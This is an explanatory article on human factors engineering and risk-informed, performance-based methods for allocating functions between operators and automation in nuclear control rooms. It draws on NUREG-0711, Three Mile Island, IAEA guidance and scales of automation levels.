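# Human factors engineering and risk-informed, performance-based processes for introducing automation into safety-critical control rooms

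## Control rooms, automation and the meaning of risk-informed and performance-based

In a control room, a small crew runs a large technical process, such as a nuclear reactor, a regional power grid or an offshore platform. The crew monitors the process through alarms and displays and acts on it through controls. Engineers call all of this equipment the human-system interface. Human factors engineering (HFE) is the discipline of designing equipment, tasks, procedures and staffing to fit what people can reliably do. When an owner adds automation to a control room, someone has to decide which work the machine takes over and which the crew keeps, and then show, before anything goes wrong, that the two are safe together. HFE has a step-by-step process for this. Nuclear engineers and their regulators have developed it furthest, above all at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses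 civilian reactors.

### What a control room crew does

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which the agency's staff use to evaluate control rooms, lists five primary tasks for a crew: monitoring the plant, detecting that something has changed, working out what the change means, planning a response and carrying it out. Operators also have secondary tasks, such as paging through screens to find the right display, and an awkward interface makes these tasks take attention away from the plant.

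All of this work serves safety functions. A safety function is a job that the plant must keep doing to protect its own integrity and contain radioactive material, whatever equipment does it and however people and machines share the work. Examples include controlling the nuclear reaction and keeping enough water in the reactor's cooling system. Each function depends on increasingly specific processes, systems and components, which the NRC illustrates with the removal of heat from the reactor. One process for removing heat is "feed and bleed", in which fresh coolant goes in while hot coolant comes out. The bleeding depends on a pressure relief system, which in turn depends on a relief valve. The indicator for that valve therefore gives an operator indirect information about whether the core is staying cool.

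Automation changes the crew's place in this chain. Some actions have to happen faster than people can manage. For example, if a pump trips (shuts down suddenly) and the plant needs a response within seconds, the NRC advises automating the response, since the operators would probably not recognise the trip in time. The crew then moves to supervisory control, in which automation operates the equipment while people monitor it and step in when it fails or reaches its limits. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), by two psychologists on the NRC's research staff, describes how far this may go. Operators used to build their expertise by handling analogue controls and also picked up cues from vibration and sound. In a highly automated reactor, they may do little by hand on an ordinary day, and their only information comes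 from the displays.

Situation awareness suffers first. This is the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, what it means and what will happen next. The NRC defines it by how well that grasp matches the plant's actual condition, so an operator who is confident but wrong has poor situation awareness. Morrow and Hughes Green add that automation can produce long quiet stretches followed by a spike in mental demand, and that people lose skills they seldom use. Crews at existing plants already show the quiet-then-busy pattern. The two psychologists expect it to be stronger in the new designs, which is plausible, but few such plants exist to test this.

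### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it as steam. A light in the control room showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. When the power went off, so did the light, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

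According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no instrument for the water level over the core, because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, which was high. Emergency cooling water was threatening to fill the pressurizer completely, so they reduced the flow. They had also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The automatic shutdown had worked, but the core overheated and partly melted because the crew misunderstood the plant's condition and deprived it of water.

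Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, examined the first 150 minutes of the accident for the NRC's own inquiry. They concluded that the errors came from the equipment, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training, and that the operators themselves were not deficient. They built a full-scale mock-up of the consoles from 280 photographs and had the crew who were on duty that day walk through their actions in it. A short operator (at the 5th percentile) standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the room's vertical panels. On the sub-panels for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the secondary system, the displays failed 91% of the human engineering criteria that applied to them. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels.

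The counts show that the control room was badly designed, but not that a badly placed display caused the accident. The causal case is much stronger for the valve light and the missing water-level instrument than for the labels. The President's Commission on the accident was somewhat harder on the crew than Malone and colleagues, who nonetheless declared themselves in full agreement with it. The Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor and named poor training, unclear procedures and control room design among the reasons for that action. Designers of the period could have done better. At two other plants, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, they had laid out the panels around the operators' needs, and Malone and colleagues judged the result more effective.

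The operating company's training programme complied fully with the government's standards, but only 5% of training time was spent on simulators. Simulators were the best way to teach diagnosis, the skill operators needed most. This finding is relevant to what regulators did later.

After the accident, the NRC engaged the Human Factors Society, now HFES, to investigate design shortcomings at American commercial reactors, according to HFES's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026). New rules then required control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles", with a console for the most important safety parameters and an automatic indication whenever someone has bypassed a safety system.

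### The twelve activities of NUREG-0711

"State of the art" is a hard phrase to enforce. The NRC takes it to mean whatever human factors practitioners accept at the time, on the strength of a peer-reviewed standard, research or industrial practice, and its staff use the review model, known by its document number NUREG-0711, to check for it. The model has no legal force of its own. It runs from the top down: from the plant's goals to its functions, from functions to tasks, and from tasks to alarms and screens. The current revision, from 2012, has twelve activities:

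1. **HFE programme management.** The applicant sets up a qualified team with enough authority to influence the design, and a plan for the activities below.
2. **Operating experience review.** The team collects the problems of earlier plants and similar technology. These suggest a first division of labour and, much later, scenarios for testing.
3. **Functional requirements analysis and function allocation.** The team identifies the functions the plant must perform and assigns each to people, to automation or to a combination. The people's share goes on to task analysis.
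4. **Task analysis.** Analysts break that share into tasks and list the alarms, information and controls that each one needs.
5. **Staffing and qualifications.** Tasks become jobs, and the team works out how many people, with what skills, can carry the workload.
6. **Treatment of important human actions.** Analysts pick out the actions on which safety depends, so that designers, trainers and testers give those the most care.
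7. **Human-system interface design.** Designers turn the needs found in task analysis into actual alarms, displays and controls.
8. **Procedure development.** Writers produce instructions for the same tasks.
9. **Training programme development.** Trainers prepare crews for the tasks, using the interface and procedures they will have.
10. **Human factors verification and validation.** The team checks the interface against the task analysis and against HFE guidelines, then has crews run scenarios with the complete design. Serious faults go back for correction.
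11. **Design implementation.** The applicant confirms that the plant as built matches the design that passed.
12. **Human performance monitoring.** The plant's owner keeps checking that the conclusions of the tests still hold as the years pass and the equipment changes.

The numbering makes the process look more one-way than it is. An owner may set a crew size at the start, based on earlier plants or a wish to employ fewer people, and must then revisit it as the design develops. Changes to a working plant enter the process partway through. The NRC gives the example of a new feedwater control system that is more automated than the old one. It changes what operators do with the feedwater and may also affect how well they do seemingly unrelated tasks.

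### Why the NRC reviews the design process

The NRC's *Human factors engineering program review model* (1994), the first edition of the model, gave two reasons for reviewing the design process as well as the finished control room. The practical reason was that the first companies to apply for certification of a new reactor design had submitted no detailed design, so the staff had no finished control room to inspect. The other was that many significant human factors problems arise early in design. A poor decision about who does what is easy to change on paper, but harder to change once the displays, procedures and training have been designed around it.

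An applicant can therefore submit an implementation plan before doing the work. The plan sets out how the team will carry out an activity. NRC staff check that it is complete, that its steps are detailed enough for different engineers to reach consistent results, and that someone can verify the outcome. If certification comes before the results exist, the agency can base its safety finding on the plan, provided that inspections and tests follow. This approach carries some risk, because a team can follow a sound method and still produce a confusing screen. In *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*, O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012), who helped to write the current revision, put the greatest confidence in a design that has a qualified team, proper analyses, proven technology and thorough testing behind it. This is a professional judgement, and the final decision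 on a design still depends on the tests.

### Risk-informed and performance-based

The NRC defined "risk-informed" and "performance-based" in a white paper that the Commission's secretary sent to the agency's staff in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999). "Risk-informed" describes how a regulator decides what deserves attention, and "performance-based" describes the form that a requirement takes, though people often confuse the two.

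The white paper defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In a hypothetical case, a cooling pump fails and the crew must start a backup. Under a deterministic approach, engineers assume that the pump has failed, calculate how soon the backup must start, and require a design that can handle the failure with a safety margin. This approach answers the first and third questions but addresses likelihood only implicitly, through the choice of which accidents to assume.

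Under a risk-based approach, the decision would rest solely on the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of accident sequences that estimates how often each occurs and with what consequences. If failure to start the backup pump added almost nothing to the estimated frequency of core damage, the action would come off the list. The Commission does not endorse this approach because PRA results are too uncertain. One source of uncertainty is completeness, since an analyst cannot count an accident that nobody has thought of.

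A risk-informed regulator uses the same number together with engineering judgement, safety margins and defence in depth, which is the use of successive protections so that safety never depends on a single one. For the backup pump, a low number would make the crew's action a lower priority. The regulator would still want to know what protects the core if the crew fails, and how far to trust the model's estimate of human error.

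If the action does matter and the regulator wants assurance that the crew can perform it, the requirement can be prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies the means. For example, the NRC's traditional staffing rule sets minimum numbers of licensed operators, and an inspector can check compliance by counting operators. But meeting the minimum doesn't show that the crew would start the pump in time. A performance-based requirement specifies the result, such as crews in a simulator starting the pump within ten minutes of the alarm, and lets the applicant achieve it with more people, a clearer display or more automation. The NRC has illustrated the idea with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by rip cord or any other method.

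The training programme at Three Mile Island complied fully with the rules but prepared operators poorly. This supports performance-based rules less strongly than it seems to, because a better prescriptive standard, with far more simulator time, might also have helped. Fixed numbers also have real advantages, since everyone knows in advance what will pass and an inspector can check compliance without a simulator.

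Performance-based rules also have four conditions, set out in the white paper that Vietti-Cook circulated: something measurable to monitor, objective criteria for judging it, freedom for the licensee in how to meet them, and a framework in which missing a criterion is not in itself an immediate danger. The fourth is difficult to apply to control rooms, because a twelve-minute response that is harmless in a simulator may mean losing the core in an accident. Acceptable performance therefore has to be demonstrated beforehand in realistic trials, and the time limit needs some margin. The Commission conceded that objective criteria may be impossible to set for some applications, and it considered the approach unworkable in those cases.

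Regulation can be performance-based without being risk-informed, since a regulator can set performance criteria from deterministic analysis alone, without a PRA. The NRC says it aims to combine the two, using risk to choose what to examine and results to judge it, and it took this approach in 10 CFR Part 53, its 2026 licensing rule for new reactors. In NUREG-0711, the treatment of important human actions is risk-informed, and the crew trials within activity 10 are fully performance-based. Most of the remaining activities concern how the applicant works, which a strictly performance-based regulator would give less weight than results.

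### Why so much of the method is nuclear

Other fields have plenty of human factors rules. O'Hara and colleagues cite a count of 174 international standards from two standards bodies and a list of more than 30 from the US government, where the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA each maintain their own. The nuclear field adds a continuous path from such guidelines to a licence. The NRC must make a safety finding before a plant runs, and it publishes the criteria its staff use to make it. Severe reactor accidents are also too rare for the field to learn mainly from accident statistics, so it turned early to analysis. The first systematic estimate of reactor accident probabilities, the Reactor Safety Study, dates from 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island then gave the field a reason to study operators as well.

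Although the nuclear industry has a detailed method, Morrow and Hughes Green refer it to aviation for evidence on how people behave with automation, since aviation has studied pilots and automated flight controls extensively. NRC staff wrote the method, NUREG-0711, for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) cautions that reviewers who apply it unchanged to small or unconventional designs may demand more than the risk warrants and overlook features peculiar to the design.

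## Deciding which functions people and machines perform

In the third activity of NUREG-0711, designers identify the functions a plant must perform through functional requirements analysis, then use function allocation to divide them among people, automation and the physics of the plant. In a pressurized water reactor, for example, hot water from the core runs through tubes in the steam generators and boils clean water around them. If a tube breaks, slightly radioactive coolant leaks into the steam, and the steam lines can carry it out of the building. The reactor must then be shut down, the damaged generator must be isolated, and the core must still be cooled.

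*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (Dickerson et al., 2025), a review by NRC staff, uses this accident as its example. The reactor protection system will probably trip the reactor automatically, and if it fails to, an operator trips the reactor by hand. The crew then works quickly through a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator. They stop its main feedwater, close its main steam isolation valve, drains and blowdown valves, and send auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the core without anyone having to control the flow. Water heated by the fuel rises, gives up its heat in the intact generators and sinks back to the core.

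### From goals to functions

*The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), written by an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expert group with members from eight countries, sets out a full procedure for assigning functions to people and machines. The group wanted to supply a method because the international control room standard of the time called for designers to assign functions formally but didn't explain how.

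The procedure starts from the plant's most general objectives, such as generating electricity safely and protecting the public from radiation. Analysts break each objective into narrower functions until the pieces are small enough to assign. For the tube rupture, one branch would run from protecting the public to keeping radioactive material inside the plant, to isolating the damaged generator, to closing that generator's steam valve. The IAEA's group calls these pieces functions before assignment and tasks afterwards. The distinction matters because a designer who writes "the operator closes the valve" at this stage has already assigned the function to a person, before the analysis that is meant to inform that decision.

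The analysis can stop once it is detailed enough for engineers to specify every automatic feature and define every operator's job. The group thought an exhaustive study of every possible task would take too long, so it recommended limiting the depth of the analysis while still covering all areas of the plant and all operating conditions, especially abnormal ones.

Each function also needs a performance requirement. The IAEA's group wanted this to cover both average and minimum acceptable performance, in normal and adverse conditions, for people and equipment working together. Before judging whether a person could isolate a generator, for example, designers would need to know how soon the steam flow must stop and how confident they must be that the right generator has been shut off. A probabilistic risk assessment can show where a function demands more than people can deliver, but the group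 did not want designers to assign functions on that basis alone. Engineers can predict how hardware will behave with much more confidence than how people will. The group saw a case for never combining hardware, software and human data in a single calculation.

### The Fitts list

The oldest tool for making the assignment is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, reproduce it. In substance it runs:

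| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Doing many different things at once |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general conclusion | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
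| Exercising judgement | |

For the tube rupture, the list gives sensible first answers. A machine should trip the reactor, and a person should work out what is happening if the instruments disagree. Some of the list is outdated, since nobody would now choose a person over a computer to store a large amount of data. Kovesdi and colleagues also report the criticism that the list treats people and machines as alternatives when most functions need both, and that a designer can't judge which is better at a function without knowing the circumstances in which it will be performed. They still consider the list a useful starting point.

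### The decision sequence of 1983

In the early 1980s the NRC published two reports that tried to go further. The first, NUREG/CR-2623, was a literature review, whose authors observed that technology had turned the operator from a continuous controller into a supervisor. In the second, NUREG/CR-3331, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) proposed an orderly series of decisions:

1. Is automation mandatory? A regulation may require it, or the function may be unsafe without it.
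2. Is automation feasible with the available technology?
3. Who does better? Analysts split the function into sensing, thinking and physical action, then rate people and machines on each, using expert judgement and tables of human performance data.
4. What role remains for people? Even an automatic function may need someone to supervise it or take over.

If complete automation is both mandatory and achievable, there is nothing to divide. Dickerson and colleagues note that this is rare.

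A matrix accompanies the third question, with human performance on one axis and automation's performance on the other. Where people would do excellently and automation poorly, automation is unacceptable and the function must go to people. The reverse holds in the opposite corner. Where both would do badly, neither is acceptable, so the designers presumably have to change the function or the plant. Where both would do well, the better performer is preferred, and in a band in the middle the method assigns no preference.

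The reactor trip is easy to allocate, because the need for speed and reliability makes automation mandatory and the technology is long established. Isolating the generator is harder to allocate, because a trained crew can do it and so could a control system, which probably puts it near the band of indifference. The matrix is therefore least useful for the part of the accident that occupies the crew most. Designers then have to decide based on cost, the crew's preferences and the quality of the resulting job.

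### The IAEA's four categories

The IAEA's group sorted functions into four categories:

- Functions that must be automated are beyond what people can do reliably. They need great speed, accuracy or repeatability, involve large quantities of data, have severe or irreversible consequences if someone makes a mistake, or take place somewhere too dangerous for people.
- Functions that are better automated are within people's abilities but are long, monotonous or risky to the person doing them.
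- Functions for people need flexibility or rules of thumb. Extreme accidents belong here, because nobody can specify in advance what an automatic system should do in them.
- Shared functions use both. Automation might detect a leak and raise an alarm, for example, while the operator judges what it means and acts.

The group also distinguished two kinds of manual control by how much freedom the operator has. In "hard manual" control, the operator follows a fixed procedure, which the group described as a kind of automation with a human component. In "soft manual" control, the operator diagnoses, plans or devises a new strategy. The group wanted designers to automate hard manual work first, whenever possible.

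The valve steps in the tube rupture are strong candidates for automation by this test, since the crew performs them from a written procedure. Deciding which generator has the broken tube looks more like soft manual work, at least when the readings conflict. The IAEA's approach therefore leans towards automation in a case where the 1983 matrix may favour neither people nor machines. But automating a procedure means specifying in advance what happens on every branch, including the one where a valve sticks half open. The group called missing detail about abnormal conditions a common failing of automatic systems.

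Another of its principles is that, if possible, a task assigned to automation should not go back to a person when the automation fails. Designers usually automate a task because it exceeds human capacity, and operators lose skills that they don't use. The manual trip for the tube rupture conflicts with this principle. I think the two can be reconciled, because tripping the reactor is one simple action and a late trip is much better than none. The same document also acknowledges that designers have often had good reason to provide for manual intervention when equipment fails. The principle applies more strongly to automatic isolation, because a crew that had to take over halfway through would first have to find out which valves had moved.

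The first set of assignments is a hypothesis that eight kinds of outside influence can change, including regulation, cost, experience at other plants, and social attitudes. At an operating plant, new automation may require cutting into pipes to install sensors, work that must fit into a scheduled outage. Designers then check the assignments against each other. If they automate the isolation, the operator who used to close the valves has time for other work but needs a display showing what the automation has done. The operator's job as a whole must be manageable on the worst day without becoming too dull during routine operation.

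Analysis on paper can't show whether the crew has enough time. The IAEA's group recommended mock-ups, partial simulations and, best of all, a full simulator that is ready before the design is frozen. The team documents the basis for each decision so that others can revisit it, and finishes with an audit. The group aimed for a satisfactory balance and did not expect designers to find a single best one. NRC reviewers similarly look for a structured, repeatable process, a technical justification for each assignment, and an account of backup as well as primary roles.

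### What the crew still has to do

The table shows how the choices change the crew's work in the tube rupture.

| Part of the response | Performed by | Left to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the reactor | Protection system | Confirm the trip, and trip by hand if it has failed |
| Isolating the generator, manual version | Crew | Identify the damaged generator, move each valve in order and check the result |
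| Isolating the generator, automatic version | Control system | Check that it has chosen the right generator, follow its progress and intervene if necessary |
| Moving water through the core | Natural circulation | Monitor temperatures and keep the intact generators supplied with water |

In the automatic version, the crew performs fewer actions, but it still needs to know which generator is leaking so it can tell whether the automation has made a mistake.

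The last row covers the newest part of the subject. The older methods divide work between people and machines, but designers of new reactors also assign safety functions to features that need neither. Dickerson and colleagues distinguish two types. An inherent characteristic is a physical or chemical property that removes a hazard. In most large reactors, for instance, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises. A passive feature is engineered but works through gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences, without external power or signals. The IAEA's group had already advised designers in 1992 to let natural phenomena stabilise the plant before dividing the remaining work.

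Dickerson and colleagues call natural circulation passive in their introduction but inherent in the tube rupture example. "Passive" fits their own definitions better, because the flow depends on pipes and valves that people install and maintain. They give the example of a bypass valve left closed after maintenance, which could impair the cooling. A designer who treats the circulation as inherent might not look for that error. So even a function that needs no operator during the accident depends on work people do beforehand.

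### Three objections

The first objection is known as the leftover problem. Engineers automate whatever they can and give people the rest, whether or not the rest makes a sensible job. The IAEA's group saw this happening. Automation needs a precise specification and people can cope with a vague one, so a function that nobody has managed to specify tends to go to the operator. In the tube rupture, the operator could be left with an ambiguous diagnosis, a failed trip and a stuck valve. There is a reason to give each of these to a person, but together they make a job in which the operator has little to do until several difficult things go wrong at once.

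Dickerson's slides on the same review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms of Autonomy*, describe a sequence that can avoid this. Where safety does not require complete automation, designers first determine which functions people must perform. They can then automate all of the remaining functions, only those that machines do best, or none. People are no longer assigned whatever is left over, but designers still need a good reason for saying that people must perform a function.

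Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a deeper objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), arguing that automation changes the work left to people. The title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which assume that a machine can take over a person's task without affecting the rest of the work. If a control system isolates the generator, the operator has four fewer actions to perform but also has new tasks, which are to understand the control system, notice when it is wrong and decide when to interrupt it.

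This is a serious problem for the Fitts list and the 1983 matrix because both rate people and machines separately. It is less serious for the IAEA's procedure, in which designers reconsider each assignment in light of the others and look at the whole job. But this helps only if the designers can predict the new work, and they may not discover it until a crew tries the system.

Hugo and Engela raise the third objection, that allocation is subjective. The IAEA largely concedes this in its document, which describes three of its four categories as matters of qualitative judgement. One competent team could classify the isolation as "better automated" and another as "shared" without either breaking a rule. Good records would let an auditor see why the teams disagreed, but not which was right.

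The American guidance has also drawn practical complaints. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, points out that it suits a new plant, where designers start from scratch. An owner modernising an old plant usually buys a commercial control system that allows only a limited number of configurations. Few worked examples are public, and the guidance focuses on the individual operator at the expense of the crew.

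### Analysing how people and automation depend on each other

Interdependence analysis, which comes from research on robots, is a direct answer to Dekker and Woods. As Kovesdi and colleagues describe it, analysts divide a task into small steps and list what each one requires, such as sensing a change or making a decision. For each requirement, they ask which person or machine could meet it and which others could provide support, and they compare several combinations. They then check that each partner can see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability).

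For automatic isolation, the crew would need to see which generator the system had selected, on what evidence, and which valve it was going to close next. They would also need a way to stop it. A comparison of abilities can't provide these requirements for the displays and controls.

Cognitive work analysis has five phases, according to *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023). Analysts first describe the system's purposes and constraints, then the functions and decisions needed to achieve those purposes, and then the possible strategies. They assign work to people and technology only in the fourth phase, and in the fifth they determine what skills the people need. One tool from the second phase is a table of functions against situations, which would show that supplying water to a steam generator is routine in normal operation but wrong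 for the damaged generator after a rupture. Another is the decision ladder, which traces the steps from noticing a signal to choosing an action, whether a person or a machine performs them.

System theoretic process analysis is a third technique, used to find control actions that would be unsafe in context. One example is closing the steam valve on an intact generator, which is unsafe whether an operator or a computer does it.

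These methods take account of how the work changes, but they are still subjective because someone has to choose the scenarios and decide which dependencies matter. The methods also take time, and Kovesdi and colleagues recommend using them only to the extent that the scale of the change justifies.

### The Idaho demonstration

Kovesdi and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which does research for the US Department of Energy on modernising existing reactors, describe a methodology with four steps. Analysts analyse the functions, choose scenarios in which those functions matter, allocate the functions to people or machines, and document the result. The depth of the analysis depends on the change. If an upgrade gives the plant a new purpose, such as supplying heat to make hydrogen, the analysts begin with the demands of the work. If the control system's supplier has already decided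 how to divide tasks between people and machines, they review whether that division is justified and how the tasks depend on each other.

The team tried this on a US utility's project to replace analogue safety systems with digital ones. Operations experts reviewed the control room tasks and kept those the upgrade would affect. All the actions that mattered most for safety went on to further analysis. The experts prioritised the others by difficulty, importance and frequency, and grouped the tasks into realistic events.

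Licensed operators then ran the scenarios on the utility's training simulator, using the existing controls. Each human factors engineer watched a different member of the crew. They recorded how long tasks took, whether the crew succeeded and what gave them trouble, such as floods of alarms, repeated trips across the room, values that they had to write down, and waits for colleagues elsewhere in the plant. Afterwards the operators filled in questionnaires on workload and situation awareness. One of these calculates awareness as

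Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is the attention that the situation requires and supply is the attention that the operator has available. Because guidance on workload and awareness measures cautions against relying mainly on this score, the team combined it with observation and interviews. In the interviews they asked about the crew's key decisions, with questions based on decision ladders.

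The team left the specific results out of the public version but did report one surprise. The researchers knew pressurized water reactors best, and had assumed that this crew would also work through procedures one step at a time, with each order formally repeated back. They had planned to organise the new screens accordingly, but the workshop changed their understanding of how the crew operated. If they had relied on desk analysis, they might have designed the screens for a way of working that the plant didn't use.

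This supports watching crews early, but it is weaker evidence that the methodology is a good way to allocate functions. The division of labour had been defined before the workshop began, so the team only reviewed it. Nobody compared the outcome with another method's, and the published account doesn't show whether any assignment changed. The plant was also a boiling water reactor, which has no steam generators, so the scenarios could not include a tube rupture.

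Kovesdi reported in 2023 that the project's decision ladders had led to performance-based acceptance criteria for the manual actions important to safety. These criteria help address the charge of subjectivity because, although the choice to leave an action with the crew may still begin as a judgement, the crew then has to meet a standard that someone else can check.

The utility's licensing route left less time for human factors work. Under this route, the NRC can approve a digital system before its factory test, which shortens the engineers' schedule but does not reduce the amount of human factors work.

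### The NRC staff's review of the literature

Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether anything published since 1983 should change the NRC's guidance. They tested 67 search terms, kept 64 and entered each one separately in three databases. After removing duplicates, they had 8,729 records. Screening the titles reduced these to 2,088, screening the abstracts reduced them to 638, and a quick reading of the full texts reduced them to 164. The final set contained 123 sources.

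Oddly, the team kept the work manageable by excluding the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 records, and they cite function allocation itself as an example of a topic that large. To fill the gaps, they used the reference lists of the papers they had found, which turned up 102 more items, 44 of which met the criteria. If all 44 stayed in, they make up about a third of the final set, which suggests that the main search missed a lot.

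| Approach | Share of the 123 sources |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | 39.02% |
| Mixed | 26.83% |
| Quantitative | 24.39% |
| Not applicable | 9.76% |

The qualitative methods describe possible divisions of labour without measuring anything. The quantitative ones use models, simulations or measurements of performance, and the mixed ones typically combine fixed categories with such data. The quantitative methods appeared about five years later than the qualitative ones, but there was no statistically meaningful trend (r = 0.04, p = 0.61), so the dates don't show that the field is steadily replacing judgement with data. Dickerson suggests in her slides that qualitative methods suit the first assignments and quantitative ones suit later stages, when the design is mature enough to supply data.

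Of the 123 sources, 112 discuss scales that rate how much a system automates, and 111 discuss ways to keep the operator involved. Nearly all of those 111 say that people should retain authority over decisions while machines do routine work, which shows the influence of the Fitts list, though few of the sources mention it. All 111 favour changing the division of labour during operation over fixing it in advance.

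That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review counts what authors recommend and does not pool their measurements of crew performance. The review also leaves out research on driving, where models of joint and supervisory control are most common, according to Dickerson and colleagues. This omission must partly explain why scales dominate the remaining papers.

In the slides, Dickerson says the methods do "not necessarily" need to change, because more capable automation changes which tasks a machine can take but not the logic of dividing them. The published paper instead emphasizes a fundamental gap in traditional methods, which treat people, automation and passive features separately even though all of them may contribute to the same safety function in a new reactor. Dickerson and colleagues propose that designers list every necessary action without presupposing who or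 what will perform it, and then allocate the actions among all the candidates. They also want designers to trace how errors in design and maintenance could spread through the system.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different parts of the problem. For the valve steps in the tube rupture, the questions from 1983 still work, even if the answers have changed. Those questions work poorly for natural circulation, which makes no decisions and can't take on extra tasks when the crew is busy. Listing natural circulation alongside the crew is still worthwhile, because the designers then have to write down who monitors the flow and who makes sure the valves are open.

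Dickerson and colleagues suggest testing allocations more cheaply on simplified simulators, where large numbers of non-experts can perform tasks that depend on practised skills or fixed rules. This approach would suit the isolation procedure, but it would provide much less evidence about diagnosis, where the case for keeping a person is strongest.

The NRC plans to publish a technical basis and recommendations for new guidance on function allocation as Research Information Letter 2026-05. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026), a list last updated on 27 August 2026, still gave the publication date as "TBD", although the letters on remote and autonomous operation came out in April and May. Until the agency revises its guidance, its reviewers use the 2012 edition of NUREG-0711. The main technical basis for that edition's section on allocation is the literature review in NUREG/CR-2623.

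## Describing how much a system automates

If designers decide only that the crew and a control system will share the job of isolating a damaged steam generator, engineers don't yet know what to build or test. The system could recommend closing a valve, ask permission to close it, or close it and report afterwards, and the crew's job is different in each case. Researchers have devised several scales for specifying which arrangement a designer intends.

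### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater robots by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. Sheridan restated it with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
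|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
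| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

For a busy crew, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because it changes what happens if nobody responds. At level 5, the steam valve stays open until an operator approves closing it, whereas at level 6 it closes unless an operator objects in time. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what it tells the operator.

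The scale mostly covers choosing and acting, but a computer can also do much of the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. In a tube rupture, they would be:

1. Acquiring information, such as readings from the radiation monitors and water levels.
2. Analysing it, to infer which generator is leaking.
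3. Choosing an action, such as isolating that generator.
4. Acting, by closing the valves.

No single number on the ten-level scale describes a design that automates the first stage completely and the second almost completely, leaves the choice to an operator, and then moves the valves on command.

### Six dimensions

The NRC's reviewers needed a way to describe automation that would fit everything from an alarm system to a reactor trip. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) examined automated systems in new reactor designs and other industries, and described automation along six dimensions: functions, processes, modes, levels, adaptability (which they called flexibility) and reliability.

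"Functions" here means the crew's own tasks, not the plant functions that designers allocate. O'Hara and colleagues group these tasks into five: four primary tasks, with monitoring and detection counted as one, and the secondary task of managing the interface. In *Adaptive Automation*, a later NRC-sponsored report, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) use the clearer term "generic tasks".

Processes are the methods, such as a control algorithm or a set of logical rules, that the automation uses to turn its inputs into a result. Modes are different ways of performing the same function, and only one is active at a time. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a navigation device that plans one route for a driver and another for a pedestrian. Changing the mode changes the route, but the device does the same share of the work.

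For levels, they adapted a scheme from aviation and reduced it to five:

- In manual operation, people do everything.
- In shared operation, the automation performs some parts of a task and people perform the rest.
- In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to, and they monitor it closely.
- In operation by exception, the automation runs by itself unless particular circumstances arise, and operators must approve critical decisions.
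- In autonomous operation, the automation performs the whole task while operators monitor it and provide backup if that is necessary, feasible and permitted.

Adaptability is whether the division of work can change during operation. Reliability is how well the automation does its job. It is easy to express as a probability for a simple device but harder for one that diagnoses faults. Even an alarm system needs two figures, one for missed alarms and one for false alarms.

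### One procedure system, two versions

A computer-based procedure system shows the crew's written instructions on a screen and can check them against live plant data. Suppose one step, much simplified, is to close a generator's steam valve if radiation in its steam line is high and its water level is rising unexpectedly. The table describes two hypothetical versions of the system.

| Dimension | Advisory version | Version that executes steps |
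|---|---|---|
| Functions | Monitors the plant, assesses the situation and recommends the next step | Also carries out the step |
| Processes | Compares sensor readings with the conditions in the step | Uses the same logic, then sends a command and checks that the valve has closed |
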